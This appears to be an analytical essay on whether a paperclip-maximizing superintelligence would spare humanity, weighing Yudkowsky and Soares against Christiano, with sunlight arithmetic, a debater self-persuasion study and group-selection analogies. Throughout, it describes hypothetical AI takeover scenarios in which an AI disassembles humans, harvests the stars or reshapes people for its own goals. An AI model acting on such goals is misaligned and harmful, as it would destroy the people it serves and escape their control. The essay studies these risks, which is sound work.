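Even if the AI had a strange idea of symmetry that nothing satisfied as well as a human being, the humans now alive would probably not be the best ones for the purpose. The AI could clone the most symmetrical person it found, or engineer people more symmetrical than anyone alive.

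Even if the maximizer wanted to keep the present population, giving them free and healthy lives might not be the most efficient way to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares give hens as an example. Humans have no more efficient way to get eggs than from hens, yet farmers bred hens to lay faster, and factory farms keep them in terrible conditions because that is the cheapest way to get the most eggs. Farmers have also bred some meat chickens to grow breasts so large that the birds can't walk. Some people do press farms to treat chickens better, but they do it because they care about chickens, and wanting cheap eggs would never have led them to do it.

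In terms of the inequality from the start, each question restricts the AI to a smaller set of plans: those that keep humans, those that keep the present humans, and those that keep the present humans free and well. The AI's preference for symmetry would benefit us only if the plan it ranks highest were in the smallest set.

Unlike hens, people as they are now may make worse art and worse discoveries when they are miserable. But an AI that could alter brains would look for whatever state of mind produced the most, and it would be quite a coincidence if that were a happy one.

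A better objection is that people often value a painting because a particular person chose to make it. That isn't true of a perfect copy or a painting made under threat. An AI with this taste couldn't replace artists with machines, and might have to leave them free. Similarly, an AI might be curious about how human history would turn out if nobody interfered, and it couldn't find out by putting us in cages. These AIs might well keep us, at least until they had seen enough. But their goals already involve free human beings, and a general liking for beauty or knowledge doesn't imply such goals. In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a superintelligence would need curiosity to learn things, since chess programs win without feeling any drive to win.

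### Humans on file

An AI that cared about history might keep records of humans instead of keeping humans. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it could preserve our brains, or store a digital file of how our atoms used to be arranged.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this leads to the most plausible story in which humans live on after a superintelligence takes over. The AI keeps the records and sends out probes to harvest every star it can reach. Far away, the probes meet aliens defended by their own superintelligence. Some of the aliens buy a copy of the record of Earth and run digital humans for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that the humans in the alien zoo can then debate whether it was technically true that "everyone died".

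Clippy's π2 already includes an archive of human brains, and storing one more file takes up very little matter that could have been paperclips. If there is even a small chance that someone will pay for the file, keeping it could easily be part of the best plan. Wanting paperclips might therefore lead Clippy to preserve something of us. This isn't much comfort, since Clippy would still take us apart first, and whoever bought the copies would decide what happened to them.

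### What if it cares a little?

In every case so far, the AI keeps humans as a means to something else. A dairy farmer who calls the vet for a sick cow may only be protecting the milk. If the farmer still looks after the cow once it has stopped giving milk, and nobody else is watching, the farmer probably cares about the cow itself. Clippy can only have the first kind of reason for treating humans well.

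People sometimes hope that this won't matter because we need so little. The Solar System is huge, so surely a superintelligence could leave us the Earth. Yudkowsky replied to this in 2024 by working out how much sunlight the Earth receives. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius $r$, about 6.4 million metres, on a sphere of radius $d$, about 150 billion metres. Its share of the Sun's light is therefore

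$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10},$$

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a hole for the Earth would cost it that share of its income. The same share of $170 billion, which was roughly the wealth of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, is about $77.

Arnault won't send you $77 just because he has $170 billion. He could, but Yudkowsky points out that almost everything depends on whether he wants to. Clippy would lose a few paperclips by leaving the hole and gain none, so it wouldn't leave one, however small the loss.

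But it would make a great difference to an AI that cared about humans even slightly. This is the strongest reply to Yudkowsky, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has made it in comments on posts by Soares. Christiano measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping weaker agents get what they want. He thinks humans would collectively spend much more than a millionth. Anyone confident that an AI wouldn't spare us must be confident that its share would be below about a trillionth. Christiano finds that confidence surprising, given that the only intelligent species we have seen is at least a million times kinder.

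A trillionth of the Sun's output is only about 1/450 of the sunlight the Earth receives, but it is nearly 500 times the 800 gigawatts that eight billion human bodies use. An AI with a hundred billion stars could light the Earth many times over with a trillionth of its energy.

Christiano also argues that evolution made no deliberate effort to make humans kind, whereas developers train AI systems to imitate people and reward them for behaving kindly. He adds that the incentives against a tiny amount of kindness are tiny too. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says an AI wouldn't have to kill us for its own safety, because even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it much below one in a billion. He still gives an AI takeover about a 50% chance of killing billions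 of people, partly because of conflict during the takeover.

Soares concedes that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying our preferences in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. The disagreement is over whether an AI would do it in that way. It might grant every wish people made, in which case only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. Or it might want to change us first. Soares thinks humans would probably do the same with a young alien species, teaching it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it whatever it asked for.

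In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI's slight preference for humans would interact with its other preferences. Many people want to preserve nature, but given the chance they might remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to change parts of it. It might also decide that nearly all life forms count equally as people, and build a paradise for nematodes, which are the most numerous animals.

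Christiano answers that ordinary kindness isn't so hard to get right. If you are trying to help some creatures and they hate what you propose, you try something else. You don't need a complete theory of what they would want after long reflection to work out that they would rather not die. This seems right, at least for an AI that cares about what we say we want. Soares's examples show that slight care could go badly, but in many of them humans are still alive, so they are better arguments against a good outcome than against survival. Soares moved partway towards this view during the exchange, giving more weight to the possibility that the AI would keep the existing humans alive but warp them.

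Christiano's argument also depends on what sort of slight care the AI has. Suppose its utility is

$$U = C + vH,$$

where $C$ is the number of paperclips, $H$ is how well humans are doing, and $v$ is how many paperclips it would give up for each unit of $H$. If sparing us costs $k$ paperclips and raises $H$ by $h$, the AI spares us when $vh > k$. The size of the universe doesn't appear in this condition. An AI with a billion galaxies would still take the Earth apart if $vh$ were slightly less than $k$, which is what Benson-Tilsen and Soares found for an agent with a mild fondness for the human region. If instead the AI sets aside a fixed share of everything it has, as in Christiano's definition, then the richer it gets, the more easily it can afford us. Nobody knows which of these a real AI would resemble, if either.

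Both versions, though, change the AI's goal. Christiano is discussing AIs whose training left them with a jumble of preferences, some of which might be about humans. Clippy's $v$ is exactly zero, so $vh$ is zero too, and it won't spare us if doing so means losing any paperclips.

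## Why the hopeful arguments persuade, and three checks on them

People who accept that Clippy wants only paperclips still find reasons why it would keep humans around. On Arbital, Yudkowsky suggests that they are treating it like a boss. An employee who wants a pay rise argues that higher pay would be good for the company. If the boss replies that buying computers might be better for the company, the employee immediately starts to believe that computers don't matter much and that salaries are what drive productivity. Similarly, someone who likes π1 starts looking for faults in π2 after hearing about it.

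The employee finds out whether the argument worked, but nobody can watch Clippy ignore the argument and keep making paperclips, because Clippy doesn't exist.

Yudkowsky draws on the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers, who observed that deceiving others often begins with deceiving oneself. Someone who believes a plan is good for everybody argues for it more convincingly than someone who knows it is selfish. In his 2008 essay *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky says we are descended from people who could persuade their tribe that its interest, and not just their own, required a rival's execution, and that we inherited an instinct to believe that other people's goals require them to do what we want.

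The essay also describes how we can overlook options without deceiving ourselves. If a tribe is about to run short of food, someone might propose that each couple have only one child, but nobody would propose that everyone have as many children as possible and then eat each other's. Our brains save effort by not coming up with options we would hate. We can therefore miss π2 because it is horrible, but Clippy's search wouldn't skip it for that reason.

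### What happens to debaters

In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele tested whether arguing for a position changes what people believe. They ran their experiments at four international debating competitions, where organizers assign debaters to a side at random and give them 15 minutes to prepare. The 473 debaters answered questions before they knew the topic, just before each debate, and afterwards.

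Some of the questions were about facts that would help one side. When the topic was free movement in the EU, for example, debaters had to estimate the probability that more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. More accurate answers raised their chance of winning a cash prize.

At first the two sides held the same beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation they were 7 percentage points apart, with each side rating the facts that helped its case as more likely. After an hour of debate the gap was still about 5 points. The sides also differed by 6 points on which side was likely to win in the other rooms, where their own skill couldn't affect the result. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect. The more experienced debaters were about half as biased as the others about the facts, but just as biased about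 who would win.

Schwardmann and colleagues also found that debaters whose beliefs suited their assigned side got higher scores. Trivers's theory would predict this, though people may also just argue better for things they already had good reasons to believe. Part of the bias arises because debaters spend their preparation collecting arguments for their own side, then fail to allow for how one-sided the collection is. The same could easily happen to someone who spends an evening thinking of uses for humans and a minute on Clippy's alternatives.

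The effect was only about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies, and a shift of a few percentage points won't make a hopeless argument convincing. The debaters also had real judges to persuade. The experiment makes Yudkowsky's account more plausible, but it can't show whether people who think about Clippy are trying to persuade it, or whether the bias evolved for the reason Trivers gave.

Even if Yudkowsky is right about people's motives, their arguments might be sound. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), he points out that it doesn't get dark when the world's stupidest person says the Sun is shining. One reader commented that mathematicians often feel sure of a result before they work backwards to a proof. Comparative advantage is a theorem no matter who cites it or why. Applying it to Clippy is a problem because it leaves out replacement, and we can see that without knowing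 anyone's motives.

Pessimists can fool themselves too. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters on both sides persuaded themselves equally. Someone who has spent years warning that AI will kill everyone also has an audience to convince, and may accept the first unkind π2 they think of without working out what resources it would use. On the Arbital page, Yudkowsky describes each π2 in one sentence.

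It is therefore more useful to ask about paperclips than about motives, and Yudkowsky suggests three ways to do it.

### Compare π1 with the reachable galaxies

One check is to estimate how many paperclips an agent could make by turning every galaxy within reach into paperclips, and then ask how π1 could produce more.

This corrects the mistake of comparing the output of eight billion human workers with no paperclips at all, which makes it sound like a lot. That output is almost nothing next to what Clippy could make from billions of galaxies. A defender of π1 has to explain how keeping humans would let Clippy make more paperclips than it could by using all the matter in those galaxies, including the matter humans are made of and live on.

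But the question is slightly unfair, because no plan can exceed the ceiling. Clippy's unkind plans would fall short of it too, since probes can fail and wars can go badly. We should instead compare how far short each plan falls, and in that comparison the size of the universe can also help the defender. The Earth is far less than a trillionth of the matter Clippy could reach, so Clippy would lose almost nothing by sparing it. A kind plan would yield more paperclips in expectation if it raised Clippy's chance of getting everything else by even one in a trillion.

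The defender would still have to show that Clippy needs to spare humans permanently, not just until its probes have left. So the ceiling doesn't address claims about what humans could prevent, though it is a good answer to claims about what they could produce.

### Imagine a time machine instead of a mind

Yudkowsky's second suggestion is to forget that there is a mind to persuade and imagine a time machine that emits physical outputs, such as electromagnetic pulses. In Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, the device checks the future result of every possible output and emits the one that leads to the most paperclips. There's no point in telling such a device that humans are very productive, and we can only ask which output would in fact lead to the most paperclips.

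The time machine illustrates an instrumentally efficient agent, one that we can't catch favouring a kind of action for any reason except its results. Arbital compares chess engines from 1985 and 2015. The older engine might lose to a fairly strong amateur, and might move its queen more often than winning required, so "it likes to move its queen" could be a fair description. By 2015, a person without a computer could explain an engine's move only by saying that it probably led to a win. If the engine didn't play the move that person favoured, the reasonable conclusion was that the move was worse than it looked or that the engine had found a better one.

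The time machine thought experiment is a good way to correct the idea that Clippy might act out of gratitude or fairness. It doesn't rule out π1, though, because the device would emit whatever pulses kept humans alive if that led to the most paperclips.

Arbital concedes that the time machine is "strictly more powerful" than a real superintelligence with limited computing power. For example, the time machine could instantly break a 4096-bit encryption key. The metaphor is meant to illustrate which policies an agent would choose, not how capable it would be, but the two aren't entirely separate because an agent's best policy depends on what it doesn't know.

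A time machine with access to every outcome has no need for experiments, advice or things kept in case they turn out to be useful. That access is the only reason it would have no use for human life experience as a source of suggestions. A real agent would lack that access, so it would have to find things out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Clippy would gain 1,000 paperclips by taking a city apart now instead of next year. If it studies the inhabitants for that year, there is a 1% chance that it will discover a trick that yields a million paperclips, which it would otherwise never find. Waiting gains 10,000 paperclips on average and loses 1,000, so Clippy should wait. The time machine wouldn't need to wait, because it could use any such trick straight away. Uncertainty can therefore give Clippy, unlike the time machine, a reason to leave humans alone, at least until Clippy has learned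 what it can.

A weaker agent, like the 1985 chess engine, might have habits that don't serve its goal. If its training had left it with a habit of bargaining with people, it might go on bargaining even when this meant fewer paperclips. People couldn't reasonably count on the habit lasting, because a Clippy that noticed it would have every reason to get rid of it. People might also change a weaker agent's plans by telling it something it didn't know.

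### Study evolution

Yudkowsky also recommends studying evolutionary biology, because biologists once made the same mistake about natural selection. Before the mid-1960s, some of them believed that animals limited their own breeding to avoid using up their food supply. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that this happened through group selection, meaning natural selection between whole groups. Groups that bred too much would starve, and groups that held back would survive and spread. Tooby (2023), in *On the False Allure of Group Selection*, says the same kind of thinking spread to anthropology, where Marvin Harris explained warfare and male supremacy as a form of population control.

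Yudkowsky explains the problem using foxes and rabbits. If some foxes have fewer cubs, more rabbits survive, but the other foxes' cubs eat them. The foxes that hold back bear the whole cost and share the benefit with foxes that don't, so restraint tends to die out within each group. It can spread only if

$$\frac{C}{B} < F_{ST},$$

where $C$ is the cost to the animal that holds back, $B$ is the benefit to its neighbours, and $F_{ST}$ is the average relatedness between an animal and the neighbours who benefit. If neighbours are no more closely related than animals picked at random, $F_{ST}$ is zero and no benefit is large enough.

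Yudkowsky cites a simulation in which altruism reduces an animal's fitness by 3%, and a group of only altruists is twice as fit as a group with none. In groups of 25, with some migration between them, altruists and selfish animals both persist. If the groups are twice as large, or the reduction is 6%, the altruists disappear.

George Williams answered Wynne-Edwards in 1966. In the comments on *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky says Williams showed that apparent restraint closely matches what is best for the individual. An animal might lay four big eggs instead of eight small ones because more of its young survive that way. With made-up success rates of 60% for big eggs and 25% for small ones, the animal raises 2.4 young instead of 2, so it isn't sacrificing anything. Nesse (1994) said good evidence for group selection would start with a trait that helped the group but made its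 owners and their relatives less successful at passing on their genes. He knew of no such trait.

In the 1970s, Michael Wade set up strong group selection in the laboratory by keeping flour beetles in separate groups and choosing which groups would breed according to their size. Yudkowsky reports that when Wade selected for groups with few adults, the adults came to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", rather than limit their breeding. If this is right, it is an excellent example of π2, because cannibalism keeps the number of adults down but wouldn't occur to anyone hoping for harmony.

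But Yudkowsky leaves out half of the experiment. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a review of livestock breeding, Wade also selected for large groups. Selection between groups worked in both directions, even though he had assembled the groups at random, while selection between individuals did not. So the experiments are evidence that group selection can be powerful, as well as a warning about what it may produce. One reader objected that Yudkowsky's account of Wade's study was "not completely accurate". The argument doesn't depend on the detail about female larvae, so it is safer not to rely on it.

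Wade's experiment also didn't quite test what Wynne-Edwards proposed. Wade selected for groups with few adults, but in the wild the groups that spread would be the ones that survived famines, and a group with few adults isn't necessarily good at surviving them. The beetles show that selection can meet a target in a way nobody hoped for, but not what selection for surviving famines would produce.

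A breeding experiment with hens had a much kinder result. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, housed hens with the same father together and selected or rejected each family as a group. Over about four generations, annual deaths fell from 68% to 8.8%, close to the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone. Average survival rose from 169 days a year to 348, and the number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237.

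In Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson explains that a hen can lay more eggs than her neighbours by attacking them, so breeding from the best layer in each cage favours bullies. Breeding from the best whole cages, as Muir did, favours hens that leave each other alone. Wilson says Muir tried both methods and that egg production fell when he selected individual hens. But the control group Muir describes consisted of unselected hens in single cages, so it doesn't test the effect of breeding from the best layers.

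The hens in each cage were also related, so a hen that left her neighbours alone was helping birds that shared many of her genes. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* describes a test of how much this matters, in which researchers bred quail for higher weight and housed some with half-siblings and others with birds chosen at random. The quail housed with relatives responded to selection about ten times as strongly as the others, which hardly changed. Deaths from fighting and cannibalism were 6.6% among the relatives and 8.5% among the rest. Wade's beetles responded in random groups, though, so relatedness isn't always necessary when a breeder selects whole groups.

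Together, the beetles and the hens suggest that selection produces kind behaviour when kindness improves whatever is being selected for. Eating the young helps keep a group of beetles small, but killing cage-mates doesn't help a cage of hens produce eggs. So evolution doesn't always favour the cruel option. Muir's hens are a case where a kind π1 did well, although Muir wanted to improve their well-being as well as egg production.

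The comparison between evolution and Clippy has limits. Restraint fails among foxes because selfish foxes outbreed the others, but a single agent with a single goal has no such internal conflict. Clippy could also plan ahead, which natural selection can't do. The evolution example is more useful as practice in noticing when we have confused what we would like with what a process favours.

Muir could also select only among hens. Selection made them less deadly to each other because that was a good way to get more eggs from a cage of hens, and they went on living in cages. Clippy could consider every other use for the cage, the feed and the hens.
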